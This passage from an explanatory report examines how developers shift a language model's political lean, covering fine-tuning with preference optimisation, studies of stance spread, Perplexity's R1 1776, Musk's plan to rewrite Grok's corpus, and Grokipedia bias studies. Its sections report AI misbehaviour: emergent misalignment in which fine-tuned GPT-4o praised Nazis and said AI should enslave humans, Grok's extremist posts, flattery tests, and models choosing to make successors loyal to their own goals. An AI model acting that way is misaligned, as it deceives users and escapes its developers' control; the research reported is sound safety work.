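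4. For values, choose a meaning of neutral and name it. An owner who wants the model to take a side should put that in writing too.
5. Run the tests on the existing model and keep the answers. Use several wordings, repeat each question, and test with and without web search and the system prompt. Let people of different politics, and a model from another company, grade a share of the replies.
6. Set the size of change that would count as success, and the loss of factual accuracy that would count as failure. Include questions whose true answers embarrass the left and others that embarrass the right. If the new model improves on one set and gets worse on the other, the training has moved its lean and not its accuracy.

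## Retraining by fine-tuning

A developer who has written down a target and saved the old model's answers can start training. Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to change a model's weights, because the model keeps what it learned in pretraining and needs only several thousand more examples to answer differently. Researchers have shifted the political lean of small models with a single graphics card. Limiting the change to the intended topics has been harder, because the weights that produce an answer about crime also help produce answers about taxes and science.

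### Turning a target into examples

Developers first have to turn the target behaviour into training data. Staff can write example answers themselves, or have another model draft them and then check the drafts. They can also collect two answers to each question and mark the better one. Anthropic relies partly on written descriptions of character traits, and trains Claude towards traits that it expects to keep the model even-handed.

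IdeoINST, a public dataset that Kai Chen and colleagues assembled in 2024, is an example of political training material. It pairs each of about 6,000 questions with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The questions cover six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science). *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one example, a question about whether the American criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people, white people less fairly than black people, or both about equally. The left-leaning answer picks the first option and cites disparities in "arrest rates, sentencing, and the use of force". The right-leaning answer acknowledges that unfair treatment may happen, but warns against generalising and says each case should be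 judged on its evidence.

The left-leaning answer makes a claim that a reader could check against sentencing data, while the right-leaning one never chooses an option. A model trained on the right-leaning answer would pick up both a conservative tone and a habit of leaving factual questions open. A more careful developer would base both answers on the same sentencing figures and have them differ on the causes of the gap or on what the government should do.

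The training set also needs questions that the old model answered correctly, with those answers kept as the targets. Without them, every example teaches the model to change its answer. Before training, the developer should set aside whole topics for testing, for example by training on crime and immigration and testing on gender and science. Holding back only a few questions from each topic would mostly test whether the model can reword the answers it was trained on.

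### Two ways of training on them

In supervised fine-tuning, the program shows the model a question and the chosen answer, then adjusts the weights to make each piece of that answer more likely, as in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues went through their examples six times, in batches of eight. The model learns to imitate the chosen answer but gets no direct signal about which answers to avoid.

Preference training supplies that signal by using both answers. The simplest common version is direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023. For each pair, the program computes a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller:

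loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(A | q) / π₀(A | q) ) − log( π(B | q) / π₀(B | q) ) ] )

Here *q* is the question, *A* the preferred answer and *B* the rejected one. π(A | q) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer *A*, and π₀(A | q) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The logarithms are natural. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As in the earlier example with the reward model, a small value of the setting β lets the model move far from the original model.

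In this example, *A* is the right-leaning answer about criminal justice and *B* is the left-leaning one. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If training makes *A* four times as likely as before and *B* a quarter as likely, the bracket becomes log 4 − log ¼, or about 2.77. With β at 0.1, σ(0.277) is about 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.56. Swapping *A* and *B* in every pair would train a left-leaning model with the same program.

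The loss depends only on how much the probability of *A* changes relative to that of *B*. It would be the same if *A* became half as likely and *B* fell to a thirty-second of its old probability, because the ratio of *A* to *B* would still have grown by a factor of 16. Probability would then have shifted from both answers to others that nobody wrote or rated. A developer who watches only the loss will miss this, so someone has to read what the new model writes.

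When every pair favours the same side, the developer also has to decide when to stop training, because widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further. If the raters are divided, as in the earlier example where 55% preferred one answer, the two groups' examples push the gap in opposite directions and it settles at a definite size.

Large companies usually add reinforcement learning, which lets them train on questions for which nobody has written an ideal reply.

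### What experiments with political data found

In an early demonstration in February 2023, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on right-leaning answers and called the result RightWingGPT. The computing cost less than $300, and the model scored as right-leaning on political questionnaires like those that had placed ChatGPT on the left. Rozado warned that anyone could do this cheaply. The questionnaire results were weaker evidence about the model's politics in general, because the training examples included answers to questionnaire items, and a model can learn to answer such items without changing much else.

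Zhang and colleagues tested how far a change spreads. They fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on right-leaning answers for one of six topics, then asked each model about the other five. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as left (−1) or right (+1), and the researchers averaged these labels to score each model on each topic. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.78 on both race and the economy and −0.21 on science. Across the four models, every starting score was negative except one Llama model's +0.10 on crime.

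The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The shift is the root mean square, an average that gives large changes more weight, over the five topics that the training did not cover. If a topic's score moves by 0.85, about 42 of every 100 answers have changed from left to right.

| Topic of the training answers | Shift on the other five topics | Shift with shared neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 |
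| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The last column comes from the researchers' attempt to explain why the change spreads. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that outputs a number that varies with the text. Zhang and colleagues ran a left-tuned and a right-tuned version of the model on the same text and looked for neurons whose outputs differed strongly. About 4.35% of neurons differed on all six topics, and another 0.65% differed on particular topics. When the researchers copied the outputs of the shared neurons from the right-tuned model into the original, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the outputs of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved its answers on the topic in question.

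They then repeated the training with the shared neurons frozen, so that their weights could not change. The average spread over the six rows fell from 0.63 to 0.42. When they instead froze the same number of randomly chosen neurons, it was 0.69. The paper describes the improvement as about 20%, which matches the fall of 0.21 points on its scale, but this is a third of the original spread. The shared neurons therefore account for part of the spread, but two thirds of it remained when they were frozen.

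The scoring is crude because GPT-4o-mini could label answers only as left or right, so an answer that moved from mildly left to balanced might count as a complete switch. The study also lacks a comparison with models fine-tuned on nonpolitical text, and another experiment suggests that this comparison would be useful.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks. Models learned, for instance, to classify news articles or film reviews, and to answer political or mathematical questions. The researchers then gave the original and fine-tuned models the Political Compass questionnaire, whose 62 statements yield a social and an economic score from −10 to +10. They used ten wordings of the instructions and collected 2,693 results.

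Fine-tuning on neutral data changed the social score significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, while political data did so in at most 13. The two kinds of data changed the economic score equally often. Training the Mistral model to summarise scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.28 points, while training it to summarise political news moved it by 2.36. The training on scientific papers probably changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions rather than its view of taxation. Some fine-tuned models could no longer answer every item, which is why 187 planned results are missing.

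Fine-tuning of any kind was enough to move a model's scores, but the content of the data affected where they ended up. Kamal and colleagues conclude that political content makes no difference to the outcome, which slightly overstates their findings. It made no difference to how often the scores moved, but their detailed results show that the political and neutral versions of the same task usually left a model with significantly different social scores.

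Testing a politically retrained model therefore requires a control. The developer should train a second copy on neutral answers of the same number, length and format, put the same questions to both copies, and attribute only the difference in their scores to the political data. Without the second copy, a developer could announce that a new dataset had corrected a left lean when unrelated data, such as film reviews, might have moved the score just as far.

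### What is known of xAI's post-training

xAI uses both kinds of training. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company describes post-training as supervised fine-tuning followed or accompanied by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", which means scores from people and from other models. To discourage behaviour such as deception, a language model judges how severe an answer's fault is, and the program lowers the answer's reward accordingly. Anyone who writes the judge's instructions could use the same arrangement to penalise answers with a political slant. xAI does not report doing so.

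The human side of fine-tuning is better documented because Business Insider described a guide that warned tutors about "woke ideology". Snoswell's commentary on the extremist posts of July 2025, *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, draws two more rules from that reporting. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

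Each rule is sensible, but they conflict when a user is biased on a question where one side is wrong. The tutor then has to decide whether correcting the user imposes an opinion or avoids false balance. Tutors told to watch for one ideology will probably decide more of these cases against it, and the reward model will learn that pattern from their ratings. How much this changed Grok's answers is unknown, because xAI has not published the ratings or compared models trained with and without them.

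xAI also discloses little about this work. Stanford CRFM is a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure. Its *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for naming the sources of its human-made training data and zero for publishing the instructions given to the people who produce it.

xAI has nevertheless made claims about the result. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published two months after the July posts, the company wrote that it had added safeguards to improve the model's "political objectivity", especially on controversial queries. In 2026 a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". The system card for that model reports tests of refusals, deception, flattery, overconfidence and dangerous knowledge, but no test of political lean.

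One of those tests, which measures flattery, could easily be adapted to politics. xAI takes a question from real conversations, such as one about UFO sightings, and makes two versions, one from a user who believes in aliens and one from a user who doesn't. The two replies differed substantially 36% of the time for Grok 4 and 35% for the standard form of Grok 4.20. If the users were a Democrat and a Republican instead, the test would measure how much Grok's political answers depend on whom it is talking to. This matters for any retraining because a model that agrees with everyone will seem to have lost its left lean when conservatives test it.

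Later releases have continued this approach. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 a longer training run with an AI-generated dataset for reasoning and some engineering data, followed by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated on the day it released Grok 4.6, lists the newer model as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". Grok 4.6 is therefore unlikely to be the new foundation model, trained from scratch, that some observers had expected, and the listing gives no sign of a rewritten corpus.

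### R1 1776, a retraining with a narrower target

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a model retrained with a more definite political aim. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, whose weights anyone could download. R1 reasoned well, but on subjects that the Chinese state censors, it refused to answer or repeated official positions. Perplexity retrained it to answer questions on those subjects and named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

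Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces the company's description of its steps. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. Perplexity built a classifier, a program that recognises questions on those topics in several languages, and used it to select questions from its own users who had given permission. This yielded 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company then gathered factual answers and trained the model on them.

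eWeek gives an example of the effect. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave an analysis that mentioned possible Chinese retaliation through "export bans, tariffs, or cyberattacks".

Perplexity built a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade the question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity reports in the model card for *R1 1776* that the new model engaged fully with these subjects and matched the original on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

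This target is much easier to check than "less woke". A reader can usually tell whether a model has answered a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and people who disagree about China can agree on whether it refused. In the card, Perplexity calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the published test measures evasion. A model could do very well on it while answering every question about China with an American slant or with confident mistakes.

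Some of the old behaviour also survived. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues searched for forbidden topics in a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. They found no censorship in the model's ordinary form. When they ran it with its weights rounded to save memory, a common practice called quantisation, it again gave refusals in line with the party's positions. The retraining had apparently hidden the censorship without removing everything that produced it. Perplexity's tests are unlikely to have shown this if they covered only the unrounded model.

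### How political fine-tuning goes wrong

The most predictable failure is overshoot. Training on pairs that all favour one side keeps pushing the model toward that side. A developer who checks only the complaints that prompted the retraining will see steady improvement even after the model has passed the target. In the October 2026 test described earlier, Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers. If SpaceXAI was aiming for neutrality, that is an overshoot, though search results may account for part of it. A developer who tests the model regularly during training and saves checkpoints can stop sooner or return to an earlier version.

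Fine-tuned models caricature a political viewpoint because of the examples they are trained on. People who hold conservative views on crime may be liberal on immigration, and most have reservations about their own side. A writer who has to produce thousands of "right-leaning" answers tends to leave out these mixed views and reservations. In their printed template for generating answers, Zhang and colleagues ask for the "principles and values typically associated with" a viewpoint, in fewer than 100 words, which favours stock answers. The problem also spreads between topics, so a model trained on stock conservative answers about crime starts to give them about the economy. Answers from real people with mixed opinions would help, as would examples in which the speaker concedes a point.

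A third risk is that the model becomes less accurate. The loss formula contains no term for truth, so a pair whose preferred answer is false trains the model as effectively as any other. If someone at xAI had put "the left has caused more deaths since 2016" in the place of *A*, training would have raised that answer's probability. A model can lose facts about politics and still pass ordinary quality checks, such as Zhang and colleagues' tests of whether answers were grammatical and relevant to the topic, or Perplexity's tests of mathematics and reasoning. The factual questions that the developer wrote into the target would detect such errors.

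False examples might have entered Grok's training through the replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". Czopek found replies claiming that second-hand smoke is not real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

Fine-tuning can also cause damage unrelated to the subject of the training. xAI found that Grok 4.20 followed system prompts better than earlier models, which also made it easier to misuse with a system prompt that encouraged misuse. In that test, it cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI discovered this because it tested for misuse as well as for the improvement it wanted.

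### Emergent misalignment and political data

A serious side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In a study reported in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to relieve boredom. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi leaders and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

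In the same study, the researchers trained another copy on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and that model did not become hostile. The code was equally unsafe in both sets, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant, which deceived a trusting user in the first set but did as asked in the second. Training seems to have strengthened the kind of character that would give such answers, and the model then acted like that character in other situations.

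Ryan Cooper, an editor at The American Prospect, applied this finding to Grok after the July 2025 posts. He argued that developers train chatbots to be kind, truthful and free of bigotry, that Musk considers the result "woke", and that training against it therefore activates a whole set of antisocial associations, including Nazism. Andreas Schou, an AI researcher he interviewed, said that Musk keeps insisting that his aims differ from Nazism, but that the model's output keeps showing no statistical difference between them.

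The events of July are poor evidence for this. The posts began after xAI attached an old set of instructions to Grok, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, the weights did not change that day. Training might have made Grok readier to follow such instructions, but nobody has shown that it did. The experiments also count against the broader form of the argument. Rozado's model and the right-tuned Llama and Qwen models gave conservative answers, but their makers did not report that the models praised Hitler. The makers were not looking for such behavior, so its absence from their reports is weak evidence, but general hostility at a rate of 20% would have been hard to miss.

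Ordinary political answers also don't deceive or injure the person who asked, which was the feature that mattered in the experiment with code. The right-leaning reply about criminal justice, for example, is polite and does neither. An argument for lower taxes or stricter border controls implies a speaker with certain opinions, and the pretraining text contains millions of such speakers who are neither cruel nor dishonest. Training on such answers should shift opinions on other topics, as Zhang and colleagues found, without making the assistant generally malicious.

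The danger is greater for data that is contemptuous or false. In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice. The claims about vaccines and second-hand smoke that X users offered Musk resemble that advice. Fine-tuning Grok on many of them could plausibly have made it less honest and less careful well beyond politics, even if the developer only wanted it to defer less to the media.

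Harmless-looking examples can have a similar effect if they point to a particular person. In a further experiment, published in December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that fitted Adolf Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. A developer who chooses answers because they sound like one admired or notorious figure takes the same risk, since the model may adopt traits of that figure that appear nowhere in the examples. Checking each example separately would not reveal the problem, so the developer has to question the trained model on subjects far from politics, including medical advice, requests for help with crimes, and what it would do with power.

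## Retraining by rewriting the training corpus

Musk's June 2025 plan began with the text from which a model first learns, which fine-tuning leaves unchanged. He described the plan more fully on the All-In podcast in September 2025. Grok would identify what is "true, partially true, false, or missing" in a page, as quoted in Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, then rewrite the page to remove the falsehoods and add the missing context. He used Wikipedia as his example but said the method also applied to books, PDFs and websites.

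### From old text to a new model

xAI would first have to choose which documents to correct. A pretraining corpus includes novels, program code, forum arguments and shop listings, and much of it makes no claim that a fact-checker could mark as false. A racist speech in a historical archive does contain false statements, but a model that only ever reads a corrected version can't learn what the speaker said. The selection therefore has to separate documents that assert something from documents that record what somebody else asserted.

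Grok would then list the errors and gaps in each chosen document and write a new version. For example, a careful rewrite of a 2021 news article with the CSIS counts of political violence that Grok misdated in June 2025 would state the period the counts cover and add the newer ones. If told to distrust the press, the same model could delete the comparison as biased. Both results fit Musk's description, since each removes something that someone considers false.

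People or a different model then have to check the rewritten documents against the originals and outside evidence. In the reports of his June post and podcast remarks, Musk does not mention this step. xAI would next mix the rewritten documents with unchanged text and pretrain a model from scratch on the mixture. It would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would shape the model's political answers again, however good the corpus was.

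Release and training dates narrow down which models could have used a rewritten corpus. On 14 July 2025 Musk wrote that Grok 4 was the company's sixth foundation model, V6, and that V7 was still in training, according to LatestLY (2025). V7 is an unlikely candidate because Grok 4, which was supposed to do the rewriting, had been out for only five days. V9 came late enough, but the company has not linked it to any corrected text. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that V9 had finished training by early June 2026 and had about three times as many weights as the model then in service.

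### What laboratories already do with web text

Developers commonly have models rewrite training text. *'Too much garbage'* (Kumar, 2025) mentions that xAI had already trained Grok 3 on synthetic data, text that models produce. Developers use synthetic data partly because good web text is scarce compared with what a large pretraining run needs.

*RePro* (2025) describes a typical procedure in formulas. The developer starts with a pool of web documents and a function *Q* that scores the quality of each document *x*. Only documents above a threshold τ survive:

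good originals = { *x* in the pool : *Q*(*x*) ≥ τ }

If these contain too few tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), a second model, the rephraser *R*, follows a prompt *p* and turns each document into a new one:

*x′* = *R*(*x*, *p*)

The same function *Q* then scores the new documents, and the best of them join the good originals:

final corpus = good originals ∪ good rewrites

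The method also works at the scale of a commercial model. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents a rephrasing system that contributed to a corpus of 7 trillion tokens for AFM-4.5B, a small model from the American company Arcee AI. In those experiments, the quality of the rephrasing model did not predict the quality of the training text it produced, so a stronger Grok might not produce a better corpus. The choice of prompts and source documents also needs testing, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies both systematically.

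The rephrasers in these pipelines are supposed to keep the meaning of the original text, whereas Musk wants to change the claims themselves. *RePro* includes the word "faithfully" in its full title. A faithful rephraser given a false claim about vaccines returns the same false claim in cleaner prose. A developer can test faithfulness automatically by comparing the new document with the old one, but a corrected document has to differ from the old one, so its claims must be checked against outside evidence. The published pipelines are good evidence that a company could rewrite trillions of tokens, but they provide little evidence about whether the result would be more accurate.

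### What the rewriting would cost

xAI has not published the size of its corpus, so any estimate has to assume one. Suppose that it holds 15 trillion tokens, and that Grok reads all of them once and writes new versions of the same length. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the price for outside developers as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the same as for Grok 3.

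reading: 15 million × $3 = $45 million

writing: 15 million × $15 = $225 million

The total is $270 million. xAI's own cost would be lower, because list prices include a margin and the company runs its own chips. But Musk also said Grok would use "a lot of inference compute and reasoning", which would raise the total, because a model reasons by writing extra tokens and developers pay the output price for them.

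Rewriting costs far less if it covers only political documents. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled four public pretraining corpora and classified an average of 5.4% of the documents as leaning left or right. The table applies that share to the same assumed corpus and assumes that political documents are of average length. It leaves out the cost of finding those documents, a task a small model could do.

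| Version of the job | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything once | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | $270 million |
| The same, then read old and new text again as a check | 45 trillion | 15 trillion | $360 million |
| Rewrite everything, with two tokens of reasoning for each token of text | 15 trillion | 45 trillion | $720 million |
| Rewrite only political documents | 0.81 trillion | 0.81 trillion | $15 million |

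Mistakes are a bigger obstacle than cost, since a company that had spent more than a billion dollars on a supercomputer could afford the rewriting. If Grok got only 0.1% of the rewritten text wrong, the new corpus would contain 15 billion bad tokens. Scattered mistakes would do limited damage, because correct statements of the same facts elsewhere would outnumber them. But mistakes caused by a single instruction, such as one to treat a certain kind of source as biased, would all be slanted in the same direction, and the next model would learn them as a pattern.

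### Who decides what counts as an error

Most of Grok's information comes from the corpus it is supposed to correct. It usually marks a sentence as false because the sentence contradicts other text, either from its training or from a search. This works well for errors like a wrong birth year when hundreds of other documents give the right one. A model can also correct errors where it can calculate the answer or check a proof. It can therefore be more accurate than the average document it was trained on, and the circularity does little harm for such errors.

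The method fails on the subjects Musk complained about. Grok gave the mainstream account of political violence, which is correct when judged against the rest of the corpus. To get a different answer, someone has to tell Grok which sources to disbelieve, and that person's criteria then settle every contested case in the corpus. The sociologist Taha Yasseri makes a more general version of this point in *Grokipedia*, a Trinity College Dublin essay. He writes that Wikipedia reflects the biases of its editors and their sources, and that AI likewise reflects the biases of its data.

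*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested whether language models see political bias in Grokipedia, Grok's online encyclopedia. Four models, including Grok 4, rated articles about politicians from both encyclopedias, using a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly biased), the gap was 0.041 for Grok and 0.239 for Claude. The researchers worried that their definition favoured Wikipedia, so they repeated the test without it on 100 pairs of articles, and the models gave the same rating in about 86% of cases. Grok can apparently recognise slant in its own writing. If so, the slant probably comes partly from how xAI set up the writing task, which could also slant a rewritten training corpus.

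### Does pretraining text shape a model's values?

The plan also assumes that a model's politics come from its corpus. Musk's description of the internet has some support in the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled, where left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. Out of 1,000 documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open model OLMo 3, about 38 leaned left, 22 leaned right and 940 leaned neither way. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratio may be higher.

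Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in each corpus on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, with the answers of the model trained on it. The average correlation was 0.88. They stress that this does not establish a cause. Their figures give another reason for caution, because the corpora correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match a corpus it was not trained on nearly as well as its own.

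Their results also suggest that correcting the pretraining corpus would not be enough. OLMo 3's post-training datasets contained less political text than the pretraining corpus, but that text leaned further left, with 4.5 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. A developer who balanced the pretraining text but reused such post-training data would bring back much of the lean.

Experiments that change only the training text are better evidence of a cause. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 Nature study, Waight, Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing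 systems. The researchers also matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training corpus to such state media, and up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

The new documents came at the end of pretraining, so their effect was probably larger than it would be if a developer mixed them in from the start. The experiment also does not show whether ordinary post-training would have removed the effect.

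Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using text about AI rather than politics. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, mostly on the same 500 billion tokens of web text. One model also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in dangerous situations. Another received documents in which they behave badly. For a third, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the text. They then described situations to each model and offered two actions. In one situation, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The figures are each model's share of bad choices.

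| Pretraining text | Bad choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

All the models then went through identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples, so the influence of pretraining can survive post-training. The model trained on the bad examples also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because a behaviour is easier to train away when the model has seen clear examples of it.

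If political opinions behave like this, rewriting the whole corpus is a wasteful way to change them. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad text, and adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. One per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 150 billion tokens, which Grok could write for about $2.25 million at list price. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further and proposes training a chatbot's character and values from the first token of pretraining.

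Other work gives post-training the larger role. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks a model's values through the later stages of training and identifies supervised fine-tuning as the dominant influence on its final values. This result and that of Tice and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining and kept the post-training fixed, while *Value Drifts* follows changes during post-training. Both stages can matter, and how much each contributes depends on how strongly the developer intervenes at each stage. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses documents to teach models compassion for animals, was motivated by the worry that such values would "wash out" in later training.

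Post-training may also hide a political lean without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026) compares a model before and after post-training by pushing its internal state in politically loaded directions while it writes. The earlier version produced partisan text, but the paper reports that the later version kept writing balanced text under the same push. It infers that the partisan structure remains underneath. Part of this argument is weak, because the internal score shifts by the same amount in both versions as a matter of arithmetic, whatever the model writes. The behaviour is still informative for judging a rewritten corpus, because the corpus's effect could be large in the pretrained model and nearly invisible in the chatbot's normal answers.

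### The model collapse objection

Critics of synthetic data warn of model collapse, a gradual loss of information when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) compares the process to a random walk, in which small errors accumulate and nothing corrects the model's drift from the real data.

Rare content goes first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 expresses a minority view, and that a model which has learned this share exactly writes 1,000 new documents. The probability that none of them contains the view is

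0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the next model trains on text without the view and cannot recover it. Real corpora are far larger, so the loss is slower and affects rarer material, but it still accumulates with each generation.

The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), reports that collapse does not occur when developers add synthetic text to the original text instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews the dispute and cites work in which collapse persists in mixed data, or in which adding synthetic text to the original only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that with too much synthetic text in the mixture, the final model can perform worse than one trained only on real data.

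Rewriting the corpus once, under Musk's plan, would be safer than these experiments suggest. The model would work from each original document rather than from memory, so most of the information would carry over. The danger grows if each new Grok rewrites the previous Grok's version. Even one pass could make the corpus more uniform, since one model's phrasing and emphasis would replace those of millions of people.

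Keeping original text to protect the model from collapse also works against the purpose of the plan, because that is the text Musk wants to get rid of. If half the corpus stays as it was, the new model would train on the uncorrected claims alongside the corrected ones and may well learn both. xAI could keep originals only on subjects where it has no complaint, such as chemistry or cooking, but politics would then have the least protection against the loss of minority views.

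### Grokipedia, the nearest visible product

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". He had described the same procedure for training data, and Fortune (2025) connected his podcast remarks with the new site. Grokipedia is the best public sample of Grok's rewriting because anyone can compare it with Wikipedia.

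For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 99.8% of the articles in the first days. Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation, but the study was independent of it. They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. They compared the articles with Wikipedia's by converting passages into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scoring how similar these were, with 1 as a perfect match. The articles with the notice scored 0.90 on average and the others 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also word-for-word copies. One, about an Indian power station, kept Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996", even though the system was meant to find errors.

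Grok changed articles on contested subjects most. Articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial had a similarity of 0.73 to the Wikipedia versions, against 0.82 for the rest. Wikipedia's entry on media bias in the United States begins with the history of newspapers, while Grokipedia's refers to an "empirically observed left-liberal slant". Grok also rewrote Wikipedia's best articles more heavily than its weakest ones. One would expect the reverse if the aim had been to fix errors, although the best articles are also more often about politics and history.

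Two later studies measured political slant. Vlahos and colleagues used AI models to judge 1,394 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about members of government in many countries. The models rated more of Grokipedia's articles as biased. By their ratings, Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and was harder on social liberals, while Wikipedia favoured social liberals. The amount of bias detected varied widely between models. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of all articles as neutral and Claude only 25%, so the difference between the encyclopedias is more reliable than either percentage.

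Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans read as more conservative than Wikipedia's in 89% of cases. For Democrats the figure was 53%, close to an even split. The researchers then compared the lean of each biography with the politician's voting record in Congress, on a scale that runs from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). The difference between the two encyclopedias followed a line:

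shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A conservative with a score of +0.5 therefore moves 0.18 to the right on Grokipedia, and a liberal with −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideology and does not favour a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The slope is consistent with this, but the constant of 0.067 adds a rightward shift to every politician's score, which makes the conservative's shift almost four times as large as the liberal's. Their program also cannot distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions at length.

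| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Articles that cite a source on Wikipedia's blacklist | 0.6% | 5.5% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to sites that score at least 0.6 out of 1 in outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
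| Articles on politicians that AI judges rated as biased | 29.7% | 39% | Vlahos and colleagues |
| Increase in conservative lean per point of a politician's ideology score | 0.210 | 0.437 | Koch and Posztos |

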